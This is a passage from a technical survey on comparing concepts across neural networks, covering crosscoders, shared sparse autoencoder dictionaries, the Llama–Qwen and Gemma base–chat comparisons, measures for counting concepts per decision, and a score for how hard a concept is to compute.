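If w₁ has length 3 and w₂ has length 1, r is 0.75. A value of 0.5 suggests that the concept is shared, and a value near 1 or 0 suggests that it is exclusive to one model.

The joint loss favours shared concepts. Suppose the crosscoder can activate only one more entry for an input. An entry for a shared concept would reduce the squared error by 4 in each model, or 8 in total. An entry for a concept exclusive to model 1 would reduce the error by 6 in model 1 and leave it unchanged in model 2. Training therefore favours the shared entry, even though the exclusive concept accounts for more of model 1's activations.

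This bias appeared when Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their Qwen directions were typically about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. The 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

### Concepts that wrongly look exclusive

A concept can have an extreme relative norm without being exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two errors in crosscoders that use a sparsity penalty instead of keeping the K largest coefficients. The penalty is proportional to each coefficient times the sum of the two directions' lengths.

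One error is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount s to a model's activations and has a coefficient of 1. The best length w for its direction minimises (s − w)² + λw, which gives w = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat version of a model gives a length of 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base version gives 0. The concept then looks exclusive to the chat version, although the base version has a weak form of it.

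The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different entries for each model. One shared entry with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate entries, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared entry, and the analyst may mistake one shared concept for two exclusive ones. Keeping only the K largest coefficients discourages decoupling because separate entries take up two of the K places instead of one.

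Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a test called latent scaling. They take an entry's direction in the chat model, multiply it by the entry's coefficient on each input, and find the factor β by which to scale the result so that it best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio separately for two parts of the base model's activations distinguishes the errors. A concept lost to shrinkage remains in the part that the crosscoder fails to rebuild, while a decoupled concept is in the part that it rebuilds with other entries.

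In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the crosscoder with the penalty labelled 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed the test. A crosscoder that kept only the largest coefficients mislabelled far fewer entries as exclusive. The entries it correctly labelled included concepts for false information given by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and various reasons for refusing a request.

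Minder and colleagues also tested whether these concepts affect the output. They added the chat directions of selected entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the crosscoder that kept the largest coefficients, they tested the 3,176 entries with the most extreme norms. Near the start of a response, adding the more extreme half reduced the divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50 per cent, and adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. For the crosscoder with the penalty, latent scaling identified the entries that mattered, but the relative norm did not.

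Latent scaling places a direction from one model in the other's activation space. This works only because the chat model started as a copy of the base model. For Llama and Qwen, the regression from the previous section could serve as a check instead.

### Reserving entries for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias towards shared concepts with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. In advance, they divide the dictionary into entries for model 1, entries for model 2 and shared entries. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations using only that model's entries and the shared ones. An entry reserved for model 1 has a direction of exactly zero in model 2, and its training depends only on model 1's error, so it no longer competes with entries that help both models.

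A test of the method used synthetic data with known concepts. The concepts were 2,048 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to each of two artificial models. Each data point combined a few active concepts. For the second model, the directions were transformed with a random matrix and a shift to imitate the unrelated axes of a different architecture. An entry counted as having found a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

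The dedicated crosscoder found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard one, particularly when there were fewer dictionary entries than concepts. Both learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated version. The dedicated version also usually produced more false alarms, meaning supposedly exclusive entries that represented a shared concept or no concept.

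Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. It is less suitable for counting concepts, because every false alarm inflates the count. The synthetic test is also easier than a real comparison in that a single linear transformation and a shift exactly relate the shared concepts of the two artificial models, whereas real models may represent the same concept in ways that no linear map can relate.

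### Comparing Llama with Qwen

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same input. With images, one can match patches by position, as Thasarathan and colleagues did after resampling DINOv2's finer grid. Matching by position may not work for language models, because two models may split the same text into different tokens. One might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9".

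Jiralerspong and Bricken align the two models' tokens by comparing the text they represent. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at "1989" with those at "9". They use the last token of each piece on the assumption that its activations summarise the whole piece. The procedure aligned 99.2 per cent of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen. Most failures involved chats with unusual characters, so there may be less data for concepts related to emoji or special symbols.

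The main comparison used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 5 per cent reserved for each model. Besides Qwen's concept for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the crosscoder found narrower Qwen concepts for the sovereignty of Taiwan, the political status of Hong Kong and the "debt trap" debate about Chinese lending. In Llama, it found a concept for American exceptionalism. Increasing this concept's activity made Llama assert American superiority, but the corresponding intervention had no effect on Qwen. A standard crosscoder explained the same share of variance (82 per cent) but found only one, less exclusive version of the Communist Party concept.

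These results varied across the five runs, except for the Communist Party concept. American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese political concepts appeared in two or three. A concept's absence from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken calculated a score as follows:

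1. Train a linear map, with an offset, from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use it to translate an entry's direction into the other model's activation space.
3. Add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, at strengths from 0 to 10, and collect the responses to three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5.
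5. Subtract the rating from 6.

An entry for legal time limits scored 1 because it made both models dwell on the word "problem". An entry for floating islands scored 5 because it made Llama describe floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Entries reserved for one model scored 5 more often than the most extreme entries of the standard crosscoder. Shared entries scored almost the same with both methods, which suggests that the dedicated crosscoder isolates exclusive entries better.

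A score of 5 is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the other model. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so the linear map may have failed to translate the direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar distinction. They write that Llama may still represent alignment with the Communist Party but has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for it. The score also covers only entries with an interpretable effect on the responses, so it may not describe the rest of the dictionary.

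### Counting exclusive concepts after joint training

Reserving 5 per cent of 131,072 entries each for Llama and Qwen gives each model 6,554 exclusive entries and leaves 117,964 shared ones. These numbers are settings and don't measure how many exclusive concepts each model has. If Llama had 2,000 exclusive concepts and Qwen had 20,000, each would still have 6,554 reserved entries. Llama's surplus entries would hold shared concepts or noise, and most of Qwen's exclusive concepts would have no reserved entry.

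To estimate the number of genuine exclusives, an analyst could test a sample of each model's reserved entries and repeat the procedure with different reserved shares. Shares of 1, 3 and 5 per cent reserve 1,311, 3,932 and 6,554 entries per model. If the estimates were 1,000, 2,000 and 2,100, the number would be levelling off well below the number of reserved entries. Estimates of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 would mean that the reserved share was still determining the result. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained versions with 1 and 3 per cent, which found the two broad political concepts but missed some of the narrower ones. These shares may have been too small, but chance could also explain the missing concepts, since the narrower ones varied even between runs with the same share.

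*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) presents a method that learns the split between shared and private dictionaries instead of fixing it in advance. Each entry has a learned number between 0 and 1 that determines how far it belongs to the shared dictionary or to the separate private ones. For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54 per cent of the variance, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60 per cent. The method also worked with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. However, the split still depends on the chosen weight of an extra loss term that rewards reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone.

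In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a crosscoder jointly on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and a dense model, which uses all its parts for every token. Both models had five layers, the same training data of about 1 billion tokens, and the same number of parameters active per token. Of the crosscoder's entries, 910 were exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 were exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 were shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised concepts.

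The training is well controlled, but the counts depend on a loose definition of "exclusive". An entry counted as exclusive to the dense model even if its direction in the other model was up to 60 per cent as long, whereas Minder and colleagues allowed only 20 per cent. The entries did not fall into separate exclusive and shared groups, so a different cut-off could change the counts considerably. Also, if the dense model's activations are larger overall, its directions will tend to be longer even for shared concepts. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift towards the chat model in their comparison.

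Chaudhari and colleagues first tried a standard crosscoder, which classified many entries as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated sharing, and switched to a version that forces some shared entries to have the same direction in both models. But the two models were trained independently, so their units do not correspond, and one would expect a similarity near zero even for a concept that both models have. The new version may therefore have classified some shared concepts as exclusive. The difference between 910 and 3,226 may be real, but it would be more convincing if it held at several cut-offs, over repeated runs and with activations of equal scale.

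### Testing each model separately

A crosscoder gives both models the same coefficients by construction, so matching coefficients are not evidence that the models agree. Dhimoila and colleagues found that when they used each model's encoder alone, the encoders generally could not translate between the models and did not produce matching concepts. Their alternative trains an encoder for each model and penalises differences between the coefficients. It matched or outperformed crosscoders and Universal SAEs on the measures those methods target.

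Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary, SharedSAE, on four language models with about 1 billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Training selects the active entries using all four models together half of the time and a single randomly selected model the other half, which prepares each encoder to work alone. In tests, SPARC, an earlier method, had more strongly correlated coefficients across models than SharedSAE when the entries were selected jointly, but less strongly correlated ones when they were selected separately for each model.

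The share of variance explained also changed when SPARC's encoders had to work alone:

| Method | Joint choice, average | Each model alone, average | Gemma-3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | – | 0.574 | 0.233 |

To measure how many models use an entry, Ognev and colleagues calculate (Σn)² / Σn², where n is the number of tokens for which each model alone selects the entry. For the "fence" entry, this would be 1,000² / (600² + 300² + 100²) = 2.2 out of 3 models. All four models used most entries in SharedSAE almost equally, whereas many entries in the other shared dictionaries served mainly one model. The models were the same each time, so the number of entries that look exclusive depends partly on the training procedure.

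A shared entry may also play a different role in each model. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each entry affected each model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Descriptions of what activates an entry transferred better.

A shared dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if the models have many exclusive concepts. SharedSAE kept 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate SAEs explained. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a single SAE covering Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, which kept 93.8 to 98.8 per cent of the separate SAEs' improvement in text prediction over replacing the activations with zeros. Both figures give most weight to common concepts, so a model could have thousands of exclusive concepts that each occur in one text in a million with little effect on either figure.

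### Models of different size

None of these experiments varied size alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found a concept in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, but the two models differ in architecture and training as well as size. The larger model has the narrower layer, with 2,880 units against 4,096, so comparisons of size need to consider parameter count and layer width separately.

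Layer width affects the Universal SAE's loss. If every unit has the same variance and the relative errors are equal, a layer with 2,048 units contributes twice as much to the loss as one with 512 units. If the loss uses absolute errors, as it did in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiments, the wider layer contributes four times as much. The dictionary would then favour the wider network's concepts, and the narrower network might seem to have fewer of its own. Ognev and colleagues avoid this by dividing each model's squared error by the squared length of its activations.

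With this method, an analyst can also add a model later by freezing the existing entries and training only an encoder and a dictionary for the new model. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture from the original four models, was added this way and reached 97 per cent of the variance explained by its own separate SAE. One could also add several sizes of one model family and compare which entries each size uses. The results would depend heavily on the choice of original models. If they were all small, a concept found only in the larger models would have no entry of its own, and the analyst could detect it only as extra reconstruction error.

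## What it means for a model to use fewer concepts

Matching shows which concepts two networks share, but not which network relies on fewer of them. At least four different numbers can answer that question:

- **Listed concepts:** how many concepts the method returns. Network Dissection's unique detectors are a count of this kind.
- **Entries for a set error:** how large a dictionary has to be before its reconstruction error falls to a chosen level.
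- **Concepts per decision:** the smallest number of concepts that accounts for a chosen share of one output, such as 90 per cent.
- **Effective number:** 1/Σp², where p is each concept's share of the total importance.

If ten concepts have equal shares, the effective number is 10. If one has a share of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, it is 1.2. (Ognev and colleagues used the same formula to count how many models share a dictionary entry.)

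Suppose a small model uses five concepts to make a decision, with importance shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. A large model uses ten concepts, one with a share of 0.55 and nine with 0.05 each.

| Count | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 5 | 10 |
| Needed for 90% of the decision | 3 | 8 |
| Needed for 50% of the decision | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number | 3.4 | 3.1 |

For the small model, Σp² is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.0025 = 0.295, so the effective number of concepts is 1/0.295, or 3.4. For the large model, Σp² is 0.3025 + 9 × 0.0025 = 0.325, which gives 3.1. The large model's explanation lists twice as many concepts and needs more of them to account for 90 per cent of the decision, yet its effective number is lower. This is because squaring reduces the weight of the nine minor concepts, which hold 45 per cent of the importance but make up only 7 per cent of Σp².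 The ranking also reverses if we count the concepts needed to account for 50 per cent of the decision instead of 90 per cent.

All of these figures are correct. The large model depends mostly on one concept but also uses many minor ones, and "fewer concepts" can refer to either fact. The effective number is the better measure of how concentrated a decision is, while the 90 per cent count is more useful to someone who has to check everything that could noticeably affect the decision.

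The table leaves out the number of dictionary entries needed to reach a set reconstruction error, because that number measures how hard the activations are to reconstruct, not what the decision depends on. The analyst has to train dictionaries of several sizes to find it.

### How a larger dictionary splits and combines concepts

The length of an extracted list is partly a setting. One might hope to avoid this problem by making the dictionary far too large and counting only the entries that ever become active. *ELROND* (2026), a study of diffusion models (networks that generate images by gradually removing noise), includes a test of this idea. It trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster", with 32 active entries per input. These are four of the six:

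| Dictionary size | Entries active at least once | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

*ELROND* emphasises that most of the added entries stayed unused. But each doubling of the dictionary raised the number of entries in use by 41 to 49 per cent, so that number had not levelled off even at the largest size.

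An input can activate fewer concepts in a larger dictionary because the dictionary can replace simple concepts with combinations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the example of a small dictionary with the entries "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green". A blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the six combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active, which the sparsity constraint rewards.

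With ten colours and ten shapes, the simple dictionary needs 20 entries, two of which are active per input, while the combined one needs 100, with only one active. This can distort comparisons between models of different size, because analysts often make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the layer's width, which gives the wider network a larger dictionary. The wider network may then seem to have more concepts overall and to use fewer per input, even if both networks represent colour and shape in the same way.

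Absorption is a related problem. If one entry stands for women's names and another for the name "Lily", both should be active for "Lily". Sparsity favours activating only one, so the general entry may come to mean "women's names except Lily". *SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries and found that absorption got worse with size for nearly all types of SAE. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which got only slightly worse. It trains nested dictionaries so that the smallest group of entries has to work on its own. Reconstruction and automated ratings of interpretability generally improved with size, so an analyst who chooses the dictionary that scores best on those measures may get one that is worse for counting concepts.

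Some of the extra entries in a larger SAE capture something new. *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*, a 2024 post, reports that this was true of about 35 per cent of the larger SAE's entries, while the other 65 per cent repeated or split entries in a smaller one. Inserting the new entries into the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, and inserting the others made it worse. An analyst could use the same test to avoid counting a split concept several times.

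A more basic doubt is whether concepts can be counted at all. Activation space is continuous, so there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that meaning is at least partly discrete, because there need not be anything meaningful halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is plausible for those two concepts, but it does not resolve the doubt for properties that vary continuously, such as the angle of an edge.

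### Entries that pile up on one continuous family

A feature manifold is a continuous family of activation patterns that represent one property. For example, the patterns for an edge's angle could form a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of entries grew from 4 to 8 to 24, each entry covered a smaller arc and the training loss kept falling slightly. Counting entries could therefore give 24 for a circle that two coordinates describe completely.

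These extra entries may come at the expense of rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a division of N entries among the features in the data. If feature i occurs with frequency fᵢ and leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ entries, training minimises

Σ fᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Suppose the circle occurs in 10 per cent of inputs and a 25th entry for it would lower its loss by 0.002. That entry would reduce the average loss per input by 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002. Now take a discrete concept that occurs in one input in 10,000 and has no entry. If its loss without an entry is 1, adding one would reduce the average loss by at most 0.0001. The next entry therefore goes to the circle, and the rare concept stays out of the dictionary.

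The number of features that a dictionary of N entries finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n entries represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single continuous family and otherwise discrete features, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

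Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. Their best evidence against it comes from artificial families that also varied in strength, as real ones probably do. On these families, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra entries at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Evidence from trained networks is mixed. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, few entries pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In an SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction did, although these may be duplicates. The two networks also had different types of SAE, so this is weak evidence of a difference between language and vision.

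Splitting one concept across several dictionary entries also inflates the effective number. If the large model's main concept in the worked example were a continuous family that the dictionary covered with five entries of 0.11 each, Σp² would fall to 0.083 and the effective number would rise from 3.1 to 12. Merging entries with nearly identical directions within each dictionary before comparing counts therefore helps, but it combines only the closest neighbours. Four entries spread around a circle, for example, point in quite different directions and would stay separate.

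### How the dictionary needed grows with the model

The most direct evidence on model size comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which held the number of active dictionary entries fixed and found that larger language models required larger SAEs to reach the same squared error. The error also fell more slowly for larger models as the dictionary grew. Larger models therefore have more concepts if we count concepts by the number of dictionary entries needed to reach a given error.

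That count is extremely sensitive to the error one chooses. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their SAEs for GPT-4. With 50 active entries, it reduces to

error ≈ 1.68 N^−0.181 + 0.19

where N is the number of dictionary entries. Solving it for N gives:

| Target error | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | About 0.4 million |
| 0.30 | About 4 million |
| 0.25 | About 100 million |
| 0.19 | Out of reach at any size |

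The figure for 0.25 is an extrapolation. Under the formula, a second model with an error only 0.02 higher at every dictionary size would need about three times as many entries to reach 0.30. A small difference in how well the two SAEs were trained could produce that difference in error.

The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal blog post, compared SAEs with eight active entries on language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the middle layer, the larger model's SAE explained more of the variance (96.1 against 80.7 per cent) but also had a higher relative error (0.58 against 0.51). The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance. A few tokens with very large activations probably dominate the explained variance but not the relative error. The experiment is small and informal, but the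 arithmetic applies to any pair of models whose activations differ in scale.

A higher error also does not necessarily mean more concepts. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A larger dictionary helped more in some layers than in others, and helped relatively little in the middle and final layers. The best single predictors of this benefit were measures of how strongly the activations curve. In both models, they predicted the benefit better than depth did when tested on blocks of layers left out of the fit.

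Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial datasets that varied them independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed data with no curvature almost perfectly. A sparse sum of directions cannot match a curved surface exactly, so some error may remain even when every concept has an entry in the dictionary.

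If a larger model needs more dictionary entries, it may have more concepts, or its concepts may be more curved. The result of Gao and colleagues is consistent with both explanations. Zaher and colleagues fitted their two models separately and did not estimate how the required dictionary size grows with model size.

The size of a published SAE dictionary may also depend more on the computing budget than on the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the new edition of a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that the best number of entries grows with the computing budget, approximately as a power law. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models SAE error as depending jointly on dictionary size and the diversity of the training activations. It would be fairer to train SAEs of several sizes on the same data for both models and report the whole curve of error against dictionary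 size, using more than one measure of error.

### Concepts that account for one decision

Counting concepts per decision avoids some of these problems because it leaves out entries that contribute nothing to the output. De Santis and colleagues define the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) this way for concept bottleneck models. These networks score a set of named concepts and then classify the input by a weighted sum of the scores. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover a share τ of the total contribution, usually 95 per cent. The 90 per cent row in the worked example is the same calculation for a single decision with τ = 0.9.

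An older measure counts the non-zero weights for each class, which penalises classes with varied members. A pineapple may appear whole in a field or peeled on a plate, so the class needs many concepts, although any one photograph involves only a few. The older measure also limits the total number of concepts, since a model with three classes and five non-zero weights per class can use at most 15, whereas NCC has no such limit.

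De Santis and colleagues built their bottleneck models from concepts that an SAE had extracted from an existing network. They did not use NCC to discover how many concepts that network uses. Instead, they increased the sparsity of the final classifier until NCC was 5, then measured the accuracy:

| Dataset | Original network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy at NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 72.2% |
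| Birds | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 73.7% |

One could compare two networks in the same way, by fixing NCC and measuring how much accuracy each loses on the same dataset. A smaller loss would mean that a few concepts per decision can reproduce more of what that network does. It would not show that the original network decides this way, because the bottleneck model replaces the network's final computation.

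A low NCC can also be misleading. Concept scores may carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name, a problem known as leakage. De Santis and colleagues tested for it by replacing the concepts with random words. One earlier method looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it. With random words, that method nearly matched the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, because a concept that occurs only in images of one species is almost a label for that species. In the new method, real concepts did better than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference largely disappeared at 10 or more. An analyst comparing two networks should therefore run the random-word test on both.

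By default, NCC averages over all classes, including the ones the network did not predict, which on ImageNet are 999 of the 1,000 classes for each image. The version that covers only the predicted class is closer to what people usually mean by the concepts behind a decision.

### The smallest set of concepts that keeps the answer

Another approach is to erase concepts and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds of minimal set. Erasing every concept outside a sufficient set leaves the prediction unchanged. Erasing only the concepts in a contrastive set changes the prediction. Each set is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

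Suppose a network predicts "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both sea and a hull. For an image with all three, the minimal sufficient sets are {harbour} and {sea, hull}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, hull}. The smallest sufficient set has one concept, although the network can use three. If the network could not detect harbours, it would use only two concepts, but its smallest sufficient set would grow to two. A small sufficient set may therefore indicate redundancy.

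Canizales and colleagues searched for such sets in classifiers based on CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19. They usually found many per image, and the number depended on the search algorithm. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, two algorithms that used the same method of erasing concepts found averages of 43 and 548 sufficient sets per image. In most cases, ten or fewer sets were enough to explain all the images that showed a given behaviour, such as trucks classified correctly.

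Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets did. This partly follows from the definition, because {harbour, sea} cannot be minimal for any image where {harbour} is enough, so it is weak evidence that the decisions are simple. Some of the common sets also look implausible. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" alone and "coal" alone were among the five sets that applied to the most images in CLIP. This could mean that the model relies on something irrelevant, or that the direction for "coal" also carries other information.

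The experiment does not compare models by size. The vocabulary had 150 concepts for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet-18, and a larger vocabulary allows more possible sets. A comparison of two models would need to use the same vocabulary, erasure method and search for both, and report the number of minimal sets as well as the size of the smallest.

### Larger models tend to need fewer pixels

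A similar test with pixels does cover models of different sizes. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, examined 15 image classifiers, three from each of five architectures. Their tool blanks out parts of an image and ranks the pixels by how much they help to preserve the model's answer. It then adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the original answer returns. The result is only approximately the smallest set, because finding the true minimum would take too long. These are seven of the averages over 500 labelled ImageNet images:

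| Model | Pixels needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge, version 1 | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 8.1% | 88.0% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| ViT Huge, version 1 | 15.6% | 88.2% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

Larger models tended to need fewer pixels, but ViT Huge needed more than ViT Large, and the models also differed in their pretraining data. EVA and ConvNeXt V2, which needed the fewest, both learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, so they may cope better with a mostly blank picture. Kelly and colleagues also relate the small pixel sets to tolerance of unnatural images, and suggest the sets may be a sign of overfitting.

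The result is about pixels, not concepts. Five per cent of a photograph can show an eye, fur and the edge of an ear, while a quarter of it may show only sky. A large model might need fewer pixels because it recognises more concepts in small details, so it could be relying on more concepts rather than fewer.

### Effective numbers based on entropy

Another way to define an effective number is 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy. Like 1/Σp², this gives 10 for ten equal shares, but it gives minor concepts more weight. In the worked example, it is 3.9 for the small model and 5.3 for the large one, so the large model now has the higher effective number. A claim that depends on which formula is used is too fragile to support a conclusion about the models.

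Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, apply the entropy formula to whole networks. Their "concept" is the simple linear classifier that best approximates the network near one training example, rather than a property of inputs. They measure how often each pair of these classifiers agrees and store the results in a similarity matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, replace p in the formula. If half of the examples give one classifier, the other half give another, and the two never agree, there are two eigenvalues of 0.5. The entropy, which they call conceptual capacity, is then 1, and the network has 2¹ = 2 independent concepts.

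A larger network can have a lower conceptual capacity than a smaller one. On two image datasets, a ResNet-101 with 42.7 million parameters had a lower capacity than a VGG16 with 33.6 million. The ResNet-101 also made more errors on new images, although within each architecture, networks with lower capacity generally made fewer errors. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that comparing capacities across architectures may not be meaningful, because different architectures can produce very different sets of local classifiers. The measure is better suited to comparing networks that share an architecture but differ in their training.

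## Judging whether a model's concepts are more basic

Two networks may use the same number of concepts but different kinds. One might recognise a zebra by its stripes and another by the shape of its head. Most people would call stripes the more basic concept, but "basic" has several meanings, and a concept can be basic in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "basic"

A concept may be basic because:

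- it is low on a human scale that runs from colours and textures through parts to whole objects
- a network can compute it from the input in few steps
- it depends on only a small part of the input
- it is tied to surface form rather than meaning, like a concept for the word "small" as opposed to one for smallness in any language

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how easily a ResNet-50 computes its concepts. The table sets four of their results beside rough judgements of the concepts' place on the human scale and their extent:

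| Concept | Human scale | For the ResNet-50 to compute | Usual extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Low (colour) | Easy | Large |
| Watermark | High (printed text) | Easy | Varies |
| Curve | Low (line) | Hard | Varies |
| Whiskers | Middle (part) | Hard | Small |

Sky is basic in every respect except that it takes up a lot of space. Whiskers take up little space but were among the hardest concepts to compute. Fel and colleagues point out that whiskers and insect legs are both thin filaments, which current networks have trouble tracing.

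Even the human scale can be hard to apply, because a concept's name may not show what the network detects. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for "snake" at several layers of ResNet-18s and estimated which training images influenced each probe most. These images showed snake-like textures at an early layer and whole snakes at deeper layers. Two networks could therefore both have a "snake" concept although one detects only a texture. The study covers just two concepts, but one such case is enough to show that concepts with the same name may not be at the same level.

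In language models, a concept tied to surface form can take more steps to compute than an abstract one. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model mostly used concepts that all three languages share, and these then activated concepts for a particular language's word for "large". The word-specific concepts are closer to surface form, but the model reaches them after the shared ones.

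### How the complexity score K works

Fel and colleagues' score, K, measures how hard a concept is to compute. A linear probe tries to predict the concept's coefficient from each layer in turn, and the earlier it succeeds, the simpler the concept:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ

Here n is the number of layers and Iₗ is the information about the coefficient that the probe can extract from layer l. For the probes in this study, Iₗ equals the variance of the coefficient times R², the share of that variance that the probe predicts. If the variance is 1, Iₗ is R². For example, if the probes on four layers reach R² values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is 0.65, so K is 0.35.

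K is near 0 for a simple concept and near 1 for a complex one. One sentence in the paper reverses this by describing higher-scoring concepts as more accessible, but complex concepts score high in both the formula and the appendix.

The variance matters when an analyst compares concepts from two networks. A concept with a variance of 0.5 gets a K of 0.5 even if every layer predicts it perfectly. Rescaling all coefficients to a variance of 1 avoids this.

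K also assumes that each layer makes a concept as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer holds the concept in another form, which later layers convert, K overestimates the concept's complexity.

### What the ResNet-50 study found

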